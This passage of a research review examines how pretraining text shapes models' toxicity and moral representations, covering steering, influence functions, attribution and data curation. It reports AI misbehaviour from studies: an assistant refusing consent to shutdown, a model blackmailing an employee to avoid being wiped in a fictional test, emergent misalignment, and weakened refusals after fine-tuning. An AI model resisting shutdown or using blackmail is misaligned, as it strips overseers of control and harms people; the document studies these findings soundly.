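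While the model wrote, they steered the 30 heads with the most accurate probes away from toxicity, using three different strengths. They also tried asking the model to be respectful. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity rater, scored the output from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss indicates damage to its general ability.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
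|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Request in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Weak steering of the model trained with 10% 4chan text produced less toxic output than strong steering of the model trained without 4chan text, and the loss was much lower (2.65 compared with 2.88). On a second set of prompts, Real Toxicity Prompts, the model with 10% 4chan text was also less toxic at each steering strength, but its output under weak steering (20.09) was more toxic than the other model's under strong steering (13.33). Above 10%, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the model without 4chan text.

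The 4chan text also helped methods other than steering. Direct preference optimization, a form of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse answers, lowered the ToxiGen score to 38.86 without 4chan text and to 27.45 with 10%. The gain was much smaller with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, where the score fell from 39.27 to 37.62.

These results don't establish that better separation of toxicity is the reason. If the toxicity direction overlapped less with other directions, steering along it should raise the loss less, but strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the model with 10% 4chan text and by 0.28 in the other. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the same strength setting may shift activations more in one model than in the other. Probing models trained on all six mixtures and measuring entanglement in each would test the explanation directly.

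Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to force harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained with 10% 4chan text and 46% of the time against the one trained without it. With so few prompts, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

4chan differs from C4 in topics, slang and format as well as toxicity, and it probably contains far more discussion of the minority groups that appear in ToxiGen. Extra text about those groups might have improved the probes even if it had been polite. The models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion. Li and colleagues repeated a general knowledge test on models with equal amounts of training, but they didn't report doing so for the probes. Training comparison models with the same amount of text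 from a polite forum on similar subjects, in place of the 4chan text, would have addressed both problems.

The models were also small, and Li and colleagues say that developers should experiment to find the best share of toxic data for their own models. Toxicity is also not the same as immorality. A polite argument for abandoning one's children would get a low toxicity score, while praise for a firefighter might get a high one if it contained swearing. The experiment is still the closest available to an intervention on moral representation, because it changed the corpus and measured the effects on both the models' internal vectors and their output.

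### Moral, political and religious text

A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that varied moral, political or religious text in pretraining and then probed the model's representation of it. Several recent studies did part of this.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) covers more corpora than the other language-model studies. It uses DataDecide, a set of models trained with the same settings on 25 data recipes. Some recipes leave out one source of text, and others use different quality filters. To measure the effect of chance, the study also follows ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differ only in their seeds. It scores the models on tests of social bias but doesn't measure the geometry of their representations. Since the models already exist, researchers could apply moral probes to them without training new ones.

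*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) measures geometry, but in an artificial language of simple commands. The training data contained from 4% to 64% of the possible commands, and the vectors had 8 to 64 dimensions. Varying either one changed the angles between the vectors for basic concepts. The commands' meanings stayed the same, so meaning alone didn't determine the geometry.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Training runs | Different seeds? | Outcome |
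|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Sentences containing related words | Other sentences and settings | 184 embeddings | At most for a few corpora | Analogies |
| Karkada and colleagues | 144 entries in a table of counts | All other counts | None (direct calculation) | Not applicable | Geometry |
| Biderman and colleagues | Masculine pronouns late in training | Starting point, text and order | 5 partial runs | None reported | Bias tests |
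| Trhlik and colleagues | Gendered, racial or toxic text | Model design and settings | 7 interventions, plus repeats | Four, for gender swapping | Bias tests |
| Li and colleagues | Share of 4chan text | Amount of C4 text | 12 | Two per mixture, but not compared for probes | Probes and toxicity |
| *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* | Data recipe | Other settings | 25 existing models | Ten, on a single corpus | Bias tests |

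None of the language-model experiments in the table separates the effect of word counts from that of word order. A researcher could do so by shuffling the words within every sentence of a corpus. The number of times two words share a sentence would stay the same, but the text would no longer show who harmed whom or what a "not" applied to. If a model trained on the shuffled text arranged moral words the same way as one trained on the original, word order would not be necessary for that arrangement. The fairest test would give both models single words, because the shuffled corpus contains hardly any normal sentences.

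A second altered corpus should change the counts enough for the theory to predict a visible shift. Deleting the sentences that link "obedience" with "virtue" would probably be too small a change. Rewriting most passages that praise obedience so that they condemn it would affect the counts for hundreds of neighbouring words. The researcher could compute the new table M before training, publish the predicted position of "obedience", and then compare that prediction with the word's position in the trained model.

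With the original, that makes three corpora. Training four seeds on each would take 12 runs, as many as Li and colleagues carried out, and about 2,300 processor-hours at their scale.

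## Tracing a moral association back to documents

Data attribution starts with a property of a trained model, such as a vector for "disobedience" that lies close to the vector for "wicked", and traces it back to the documents responsible. Retraining a model on an altered corpus instead requires a researcher to decide in advance which text to change.

The best evidence comes from word embeddings, because researchers have checked their estimates of which documents produced an association by deleting those documents and retraining. For language models, the estimates are rougher and different methods often disagree. One large study of moral judgments relies on matching phrases, which can't show that the documents caused the judgments.

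### What would change without this document?

The most direct way to measure a document's contribution is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the two versions. Doing this for every article in an archive of 1.4 million newspaper articles would take 1.4 million retraining runs. Influence functions, a statistical technique that Koh and Liang applied to machine learning in 2017, estimate the effect of each deletion from a single training run.

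Training looks for the parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that make the average loss over all documents as small as possible. At that minimum, the documents' pulls on the parameters cancel out. Deleting one document removes its pull, and the minimum shifts slightly. For n documents, the shift is approximately

change in parameters ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × g

Here g is the gradient of the deleted document's loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. H is the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the average loss curves around the minimum. In directions where the average loss is nearly flat, even a small gradient can move the parameters a long way.

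Suppose the "model" is a single number chosen to minimize half the squared error on 1,000 numbers, which makes it their average. The average is 5, and we delete a 9. The gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and H is 1, so the predicted change is −4/1,000 = −0.004. The true change is −0.004004. With only three numbers, 2, 4 and 9, the predicted change would be −1.33 and the true change −2. The approximation therefore works best when the deleted text is a tiny part of the corpus. It also assumes that training has reached the loss's only minimum, which is rarely true of neural networks.

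### One word vector at a time

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) adapted influence functions to GloVe in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*. Like word2vec, GloVe gives every word i a centre vector, w, and a neighbour vector, u, and it adds two offsets, b and c. Training minimizes

sum over word pairs of f(X) × (w_i · u_j + b_i + c_j − log X)²

where X is the co-occurrence count of words i and j, and f gives frequent pairs more weight up to a limit. With the *New York Times* vocabulary of 213,687 words and vectors of 200 numbers, GloVe has about 86 million parameters. The Hessian would have 86 million rows and as many columns, far too many to invert.

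Brunet and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the neighbour vectors and offsets fixed. Each centre vector then appears only in its own word's part of the sum, so the best vector for "cruel" no longer depends on the centre vector for "honest". The large Hessian splits into one 200-by-200 table per word. Fitting each word's vector becomes a weighted regression that predicts the logarithms of the word's counts from its neighbours' vectors.

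The count table for the corpus is the sum of the tables for its documents, so the method can remove a document by subtracting its counts. It then updates the vectors of any test words that appear in the document and recalculates the association test score. The change in the score is the document's estimated contribution.

In a real retraining the neighbour vectors would change too, so the shortcut needs checking.

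### The articles behind a gender bias

Brunet and colleagues tested their method on 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia and 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. One association test compared science and arts words with male and female words, and the other compared musical instruments and weapons with pleasant and unpleasant words.

Removing one article changes an embedding less than changing the random seed does, so the researchers couldn't check the predictions for individual articles. Instead, they deleted groups of 10 to 1,000 Wikipedia articles or 100 to 10,000 newspaper articles, choosing the articles predicted to raise or lower the score most, and trained five new embeddings without each group. The predictions accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the real changes (r² ≥ 0.985) for both tests on both corpora. Of the 40 targeted groups, 38 changed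 the score significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random groups.

Such high figures are easier to reach with groups from the two extremes than with ordinary articles. The predictions were also too small when a deletion reversed the bias. The experiment shows that the method can find influential groups, but it doesn't test the estimate for any single article.

Brunet and colleagues also calculated association scores directly from a table of positive PMI values, without an embedding. Across 2,000 randomly generated word sets from the *New York Times* corpus, these scores correlated with GloVe's almost as strongly (r² = 0.725) as word2vec's scores did (r² = 0.803).

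The counts were much worse at picking out documents. The table shows how the science–arts gender bias in Wikipedia changed after deleting the articles each method ranked highest. A fall of more than 100% means the bias reversed.

| Articles deleted | Aim | Ranked by PMI scores | Ranked by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reduce bias | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | Reduce bias | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | Reduce bias | −50% | −147% |
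| 300 | Reduce bias | −67% | −187% |
| 10 | Increase bias | −0.5% | +32% |
| 300 | Increase bias | +47% | +84% |

The counts still contain the necessary information, since GloVe learns only from them and the influence method also works by subtracting counts. The influence method has an advantage because it accounts for how GloVe weights those counts and compresses them into short vectors. The comparison also favoured this method because the goal was to change the GloVe embedding.

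The results carried over to word2vec, which also learns from co-occurrence, though the effect was weaker than in GloVe. When Brunet and colleagues deleted the 10,000 newspaper articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe, word2vec's bias score fell from 1.35 to 0.11. Those articles made up less than 1% of the corpus, and deleting them didn't significantly change performance on analogies.

### Articles without the tested words

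Most of the 50 most influential newspaper articles had intuitive effects. An obituary of the astronomer Kaj Aage Strand increased the association between men and science more than any other article. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" was among those that reduced it most. More puzzlingly, an events guide increased the association even though it mentioned a meeting of a group for women in science.

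Some of the most influential articles contained male or female words from the test but none of its science or arts words, only synonyms for them. This can happen through second-order association. If "she" appears near "telescope" and "galaxy" in an article, deleting the article moves the vector for "she" away from words like these. "Astronomy" has similar neighbours, so its cosine with "she" falls even though the word never appears in the article.

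Moral associations could have indirect sources. A story about a gambler's ruin and shame might lead a model to associate "gambling" with "wicked", even if it never uses the words "wicked", "wrong" or "immoral". A search for explicit moral statements would miss that story.

Many of the other influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers". "Astronomy" was the rarest science word in the test and "hers" the rarest female one. Brunet and colleagues found that the logarithm of a word's frequency was closely related to how far deletions moved it relative to the other test words (r² = 0.828).

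The logarithm in GloVe's loss helps explain why deleting a few articles can change an association score. Suppose one article contains 5 of the 20 places where "perfidy" appears near "traitor". Deleting that article changes the logarithm of the count from 3.00 to 2.71. If "murder" appears near "victim" 2,000 times, losing 5 of them changes the logarithm by only 0.0025. An association test gives each word in a list equal weight, so a few articles can change the score by moving one rare word's vector. Deleting 0.07% of the *New York Times* articles reversed GloVe's gender bias on this test.

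The test is especially easy to manipulate with moral word lists because they often contain rare words such as "perfidy" and "chastity". A researcher who traced a moral score to particular documents would need to check that the result held without the rarest words.

McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, used the same influence estimates to reweight documents instead of deleting them. The method lowers an article's counts in proportion to its contribution to the bias, and raises the counts of articles that reduce the bias. On Simple English Wikipedia, the science–arts score fell from 0.577 to 0.461, and the instruments–weapons score from 1.04 to 0.964.

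Those gains are hard to judge. Brunet and colleagues had reported starting scores of 0.957 and 0.108 for the same tests, with the same number of articles and vectors of the same length. These differ from McGovern's starting scores by much more than either gain. McGovern doesn't explain the difference and didn't test the gains for statistical significance.

### Influence in language models

The GloVe shortcut relies on a small separate table for each word, which a language model doesn't have. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters by using a compact approximation of the Hessian called EK-FAC. They left out the parameters of the attention heads and searched only a fraction of the pretraining text.

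One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passage came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, doesn't want the crew to leave. Another passage described a man close to death in a desert. These passages shared few words with the answer but had a similar theme.

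When Grosse and colleagues reversed the order of the key phrases, the influence of a passage fell almost to zero. Reversing two phrases leaves most word-pair counts unchanged, so what these models learned from a passage depended on more than which words appeared together. However, this finding concerns the probability of an output, and the angles between moral directions might depend less on order.

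Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence estimates for neural networks often fail to match the effect of actually removing the data. The estimates describe small changes around the finished model, so they would probably miss any large reorganization during training. This is a serious limitation for studying moral geometry, because Reblitz-Richardson found that the moral directions in OLMo-2 1B grew more alike within the first few thousand training steps. Leaving out attention also lowered the estimates' accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523 in a test on a tiny model, reported in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025).

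Searching a whole corpus takes a lot of computation because every document needs its own gradient. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the full calculation as intractable and uses a sample of five million documents. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) covers all 365 million passages of the pretraining corpus for a model with eight billion parameters. Its method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers and scales it to length 1, so the influence score is a cosine similarity between gradients.

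To check the results, Chang and colleagues trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. TrackStar was better at finding passages that changed this probability, but BM25, a standard keyword search, was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. Many influential passages only reinforced general expectations, such as which names are common or what kind of answer fits a question. Similarly, the passages that lead a model to call theft wrong may not be the ones that state that theft is wrong.

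### Tracing a direction instead of an answer

These methods all trace a single output, but a moral direction summarizes many outputs. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the output with the activation of a chosen direction inside the model, such as one defined by the weights of a linear probe. It then estimates which training examples would raise or lower that activation.

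Researchers tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in other areas too. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half benign and half bad, and traced a direction for "evil" back to the training examples. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, trained again and had a language model rate the result. Concept Influence separated good from bad examples better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset. For an answer about taking revenge, it pointed to clusters of text about oppression and criminality, while ordinary influence functions pointed to clusters about legal terms and tax relief.

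Kowal and colleagues also derived two scores that need less computation. The first subtracts the position along the direction of the answer the model would have given anyway from that of the training answer. If the training answer is at 0.8 and the model's own answer is at 0.2, the score is 0.6. The second uses only the training answer's position, which makes it about 20 times faster than Concept Influence, but it gives the same score whether or not the example teaches the model anything new. The second score sometimes failed completely on a dataset of wrong answers to arithmetic problems, which have little obvious connection with evil.

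Researchers could use the same method for care or fairness. The experiments on "evil" traced fine-tuning data, but Yu and colleagues found the care and fairness directions in base models, so the documents responsible must be in the pretraining corpus. No study appears to have traced a moral-foundation direction back to pretraining documents.

Such a study could also test whether documents shape a model's care direction through their word counts. A researcher could estimate how much each document in a sample influences the direction, then calculate from the counts alone how far deleting that document would move the care words in a word embedding. If both measures ranked the documents in nearly the same order, that would be good evidence that word counts explain the documents' influence. If they didn't, either the count-based calculations or the influence estimates could be wrong, and some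 retraining would still be necessary to find out which.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, also work with internal representations. They describe each example by the model's vector at the end of the prompt and the gradient showing how the vector at the start of the answer would have to change to make that answer more likely. Their influence score is the cosine similarity between two examples' descriptions. When they hid harmful examples in a fine-tuning set for Llama-2-7B, 99.6% of the 100 top-ranked examples were harmful, compared with 42.5% for the best rival method and 5.6% for ordinary influence functions.

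The harmful examples clearly caused the behavior as a group, because the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.53% to 100% when they were present. But they looked different from the ordinary instructions around them, so a method could find them by similarity without measuring influence. The pretraining text behind a moral association is unlikely to stand out so clearly.

### Phrases that match

A third approach searches the training text for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the entire training data of the OLMo models, some 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data and keeps those made of the least common words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them with BM25.

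In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied this tool to moral judgments. They asked OLMo-2-32B to reason step by step about moral dilemmas and decide whether an action was permissible, then traced 26,382 answers in English. Of the retrieved documents, 96.4% came from pretraining, 0.8% from an intermediate stage and 2.8% from post-training.

The 96.4% is weak evidence that the model's moral judgments come from pretraining, because about 97.4% of all the documents in its training data are pretraining documents, according to figures published by Liu and colleagues. A search that picked documents at random would give nearly the same result. The 2.8% from post-training is surprising, because post-training supplies only about 0.05% of the documents. Post-training documents therefore turned up about 50 times as often as they would in a random search.

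The model's answers share phrases with post-training data because the model was writing step-by-step explanations and that data contains many of them, so even this overlap isn't evidence that post-training shaped the judgments. Farid and colleagues suggest a similar reason why some answers in other languages matched more text from the later stages.

They also found that only about 3.1% of the words and word fragments in the English answers overlapped with the retrieved text. The overlap was nearly the same for correct and incorrect judgments, and most matches were in the reasoning rather than the final decision. They conclude that the model abstracts from its training data instead of reproducing it. The tool discards many short and common matches, so 3.1% probably understates how much of the wording appears somewhere in the corpus. A model that had learned moral associations from word counts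 should also show low overlap, since these counts accumulate over many documents that need not share a phrase with the answer.

Farid and colleagues state that their matches do not establish that any document caused a judgment, and Liu and colleagues give the same warning about the tool. Suppose a model writes that "breaking a promise betrays someone's trust", and the tool finds ten documents with that phrase. Deleting them might change nothing, because thousands of others make the same point in different words. One of the ten might quote the phrase to reject it. A novel about a broken engagement could have influenced the model more without containing the phrase.

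Searching by meaning instead of exact wording would find the novel more easily, but it has the same limitation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves training passages by vector similarity, and notes that the system does not estimate the effect of removing them.

### Do the methods agree?

The choice of method matters mainly if influence, similarity and matching phrases lead to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, vectors from a separate embedding model, or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets and had each method score 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset.

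Methods from the same family mostly agreed on how to rank documents, but agreement across families was much lower. Schoenegger and Roth tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between methods based on shared words and those based on embeddings. Gradient-based and embedding-based rankings had almost no correlation.

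The study can't show which family is right, because it compared the methods with one another and not with the results of retraining. It also covered fine-tuning on instructions, mathematics, code and reading comprehension, with models of up to eight billion parameters, so agreement might be better or worse for moral text in pretraining. Still, the list of documents identified as the source of a negative moral association could change a lot if a researcher switched from gradients to shared words. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that gives the answer they want, a particular danger with a subject as contested as morality.

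### Wikipedia edits about animal welfare

*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) is the closest study to tracing a model's values to documents. It examined 125 edits by volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to Wikipedia articles, such as those about fast-food chains. Using TrackStar with Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers compared the influence of 36 of these passages with that of 36 other passages from the same articles. The volunteers' passages made up 68% of the five most influential passages for each question about animal welfare, compared with 52% for other questions about the same companies and people and 50% expected by chance.

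They then fine-tuned a smaller model on 118 of the volunteers' passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages. They used MAGIC, which works backwards through every training step, to estimate how each passage had affected the model's loss on the questions. In all five runs with different seeds, the ten most influential passages for the animal welfare questions came from the volunteers. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten did.

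These results support the claim that text about a subject helps a model predict other text about that subject, but they provide little evidence about values. The random passages weren't about animals, so an essay defending factory farms might have scored as highly as the volunteers' edits. Brazilek and colleagues list a comparison with other writing about animal welfare as future work, and note that they measured prediction rather than a chatbot's responses. The MAGIC estimates also come from fine-tuning on 236 passages, where each passage has far more influence than it would among the billions of documents in a pretraining corpus.

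Which documents seem important may depend on whether we measure a model's predictions or its behavior. The passages that most consistently ranked near the top contained concrete details, such as a company's promise to stop using battery cages by a certain year. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) instead measured how training on different texts changed a model's reasoning about animal welfare, and found that openly moral and evaluative wording had a stronger effect than concrete description. Concrete details may help a model predict facts about a company but change the model's judgments less than evaluative language does.

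### Documents or kinds of text?

A single document may be the wrong unit for tracing a moral association. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) argues that scores for individual documents miss what groups of similar documents teach together. Its method takes the gradients of 5,000 training documents and looks for directions that many of them share. The theory of word embeddings also supports looking at groups, because a broad contrast between good and bad can depend on hundreds of words across the whole corpus.

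*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to rank the documents behind toxic output in a small Pythia model. Removing the top 10% of documents cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents cut it by 33% but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text.

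The contrast with word2vec, where deleting less than 1% of the articles nearly eliminated a bias score, is probably due to differences in what the studies measured. The word2vec association test depends on the vectors of 32 words, some of them rare. Toxic output can involve a far larger vocabulary and arise in many contexts.

Coalson and colleagues got better results by working with individual tokens rather than whole documents. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text. After correcting for this, they penalized about 2% of the tokens during pretraining, and toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level in models with up to a billion parameters.

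Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should guide pretraining, but only by helping researchers find properties of text that they can then test on new data. A ranking of documents applies to the model that produced it, and a document that contributed a lot to an earlier model may add nothing to the next one. They add that finding which documents contributed doesn't establish why they did, and that a successful change to the data doesn't prove the explanation behind it.

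For a moral association, such a property might be "stories in which disobedience leads to disaster". A researcher who found many such stories among the influential documents could look for them in a different corpus, train one model with them and another with equally long stories on other subjects, and compare where each model places "disobedience". Matlin and colleagues also require that the whole process, including the computation used to find the property, outperform less computationally demanding ways of selecting data when both use the same total computation. They report no experiment of their own that meets this requirement.

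## Choosing training data to shape values

A developer who wants a model to behave well can remove text from the pretraining corpus, give some of it more weight, or add text written for the purpose. Several research groups have trained models on corpora changed in these ways and measured how the models behave. None of them counted how often words appear together, so their results are better evidence that training text shapes behavior than of how it does so.

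Most of these studies measure misalignment, meaning that a model acts against the intentions or interests of the people it works for, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. Misalignment overlaps with immorality but isn't the same, since a model could follow its developers faithfully and still do wrong.

### Stories about good and bad AI

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about artificial intelligence, including novels in which machines turn on their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether such text teaches a model how an AI assistant is likely to behave. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a late stage called midtraining.

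The researchers trained one model on ordinary text. For another, they replaced the roughly 9% of the corpus that was about AI or sinister machines such as HAL 9000. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a temptation and either resists it or gives in.

The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote some of the questions from articles and others from textbook chapters. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training.

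| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of good AI added | 9 | 6 |

Tice and colleagues generated the synthetic documents from the article questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question, so the 9% partly reflects practice on the test. The 6% is better evidence because no documents were based on the textbook questions, though the two sets of questions have the same format and similar themes. Each run took about 20,000 processor-hours, which was too much for the researchers to repeat the runs with different seeds.

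The good and bad stories describe similar scenarios, and each explains why the AI rejected the other option. The good stories lowered misalignment sharply, while the bad ones raised it slightly. The two sets probably contain many of the same words in similar combinations, and if they do, counts of word pairs would have trouble explaining the difference in their effects. Tice and colleagues have released the documents, so a researcher could check the overlap by counting.

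The results were different when the test was less similar to the stories. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes an experiment that used the same documents to train a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of good-AI stories, another on the same amount of bad-AI stories, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

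On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On a varied set of chat tests, the copies trained on either kind of story had alignment scores equal to or higher than the third copy's, and in most tests the kind of story made little difference. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, average scores didn't differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of story may have made alignment more salient to the model. We would expect this if the model had mostly learned which words and topics appear together, because stories about an AI that lies and stories about one that refuses to lie are both about honesty. But the stories could also have taught the model to recognize when its behavior was being tested, and OpenAI's researchers didn't rule this out.

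### What happens when developers remove text

Removing bad examples can make a model less safe. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. After safety training, nearly all the models refused harmful requests. The researchers then trained them on ordinary school mathematics problems, which is known to weaken such refusals, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

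| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same plus dialogues refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

One web page about a postcard of a lynching was rewritten as a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The moral education texts were articles, adapted from the refusal dialogues, about why the requests were harmful.

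Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This fits the experiment in which adding 4chan text made toxicity easier to suppress, but the gap between 38.8% and 43.8% is small, and some of it could be due to chance. They also say moral education brought the largest gain, but it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than the 8.5 points from the refusal dialogues. Since they added the texts in a fixed order, we can't tell how much moral education would have lowered the rate on its own.

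Tice and colleagues found the opposite effect, with misalignment falling from 45% to 31% when they removed text about AI. Their corpus still contained many stories about human liars, so the model could learn what deception was without learning that AIs practise it, whereas Maini and colleagues' strictest filter kept only the safest text on any subject. Filtering may therefore blur a moral concept only when it removes most of the text a model could learn it from.

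Facts are easier to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics but performed just as well on unrelated ones. They resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much training as models with post-training safeguards could withstand.

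O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any precise knowledge. The theory of word embeddings gives a reason to expect that filtering would not work for moral concepts either. A fact about a particular virus may appear in only a few hundred papers, but the contrast between good and bad runs through everyday vocabulary and could survive the deletion of explicit moral statements. No one appears to have tested this on a language model.

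Another limit of filtering is that a model can still use the removed information if it appears in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the biology removed from their training data, the models used it to answer questions correctly. This limit matters more for values than for facts, because a user who asks for help with something cruel usually describes it, and so supplies much of what the filter removed.

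### Adding reasons, and who gives them

If adding text works better than removing it, a developer has to decide what to add. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added moral comments to the corpus. Another language model read part of a web document and wrote a first-person reflection on it, guided by a list of principles that the researchers call a constitution. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and appeared in about 10% of documents, but made up only 0.55% of the tokens.

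The researchers trained models with three billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Some models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, some only near the end, and some not at all. Another model did not learn from documents rated harmful. All of the models then went through the same post-training, which used example answers written in the same voice as the reflections.

On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the model trained on reflections throughout made the risky choice about 18 percentage points less often than the model trained without them. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. The model trained with harmful text filtered out ranked learning and creativity highest, as did the unfiltered model, so removing harmful text did not change the order of the model's main values in this experiment.

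Minder and colleagues found that reflections added only near the end of pretraining made the model harder to trick into harmful answers but didn't change its values. Tice and colleagues found that adding stories about good AIs in the last 1% of base training was almost as effective as adding them throughout (15.2% misaligned choices after post-training, compared with 13.2%). Their test questions closely resembled the stories, while Minder and colleagues' dilemmas didn't resemble the reflections. Text added late in training may therefore be enough to teach a model what to do in familiar situations but not in unfamiliar ones.

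In a smaller experiment, Minder and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on several versions of the reflections. Third-person reflections barely improved the model's adherence to the constitution, although they presumably used much of the same moral vocabulary as the first-person ones. Pair counts would reflect little of this difference because they don't identify the speaker. First-person reflections resemble the answers used in post-training, which may be the main reason they worked better.

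Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has used the paper's methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an employee in a fictional test where the AI learns that the employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories of admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

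Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on correct actions reduced misaligned behavior more when the training data included the reasons for them. Training on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the tests lowered the rate of misaligned behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the conversations also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well.

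### What survives later training

Pretraining data matters to users only if its effects survive post-training, as they did in Tice and colleagues' experiment. All four models had the same post-training on example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. When then prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on stories about good AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on stories about bad AIs was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text.

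Other studies found that post-training can set a model's opinions quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion at many points during post-training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was supportive of the topic, opposed to it or neutral. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 in one Llama model, mostly in the first tenth of that training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, made the same model more supportive of immigration.

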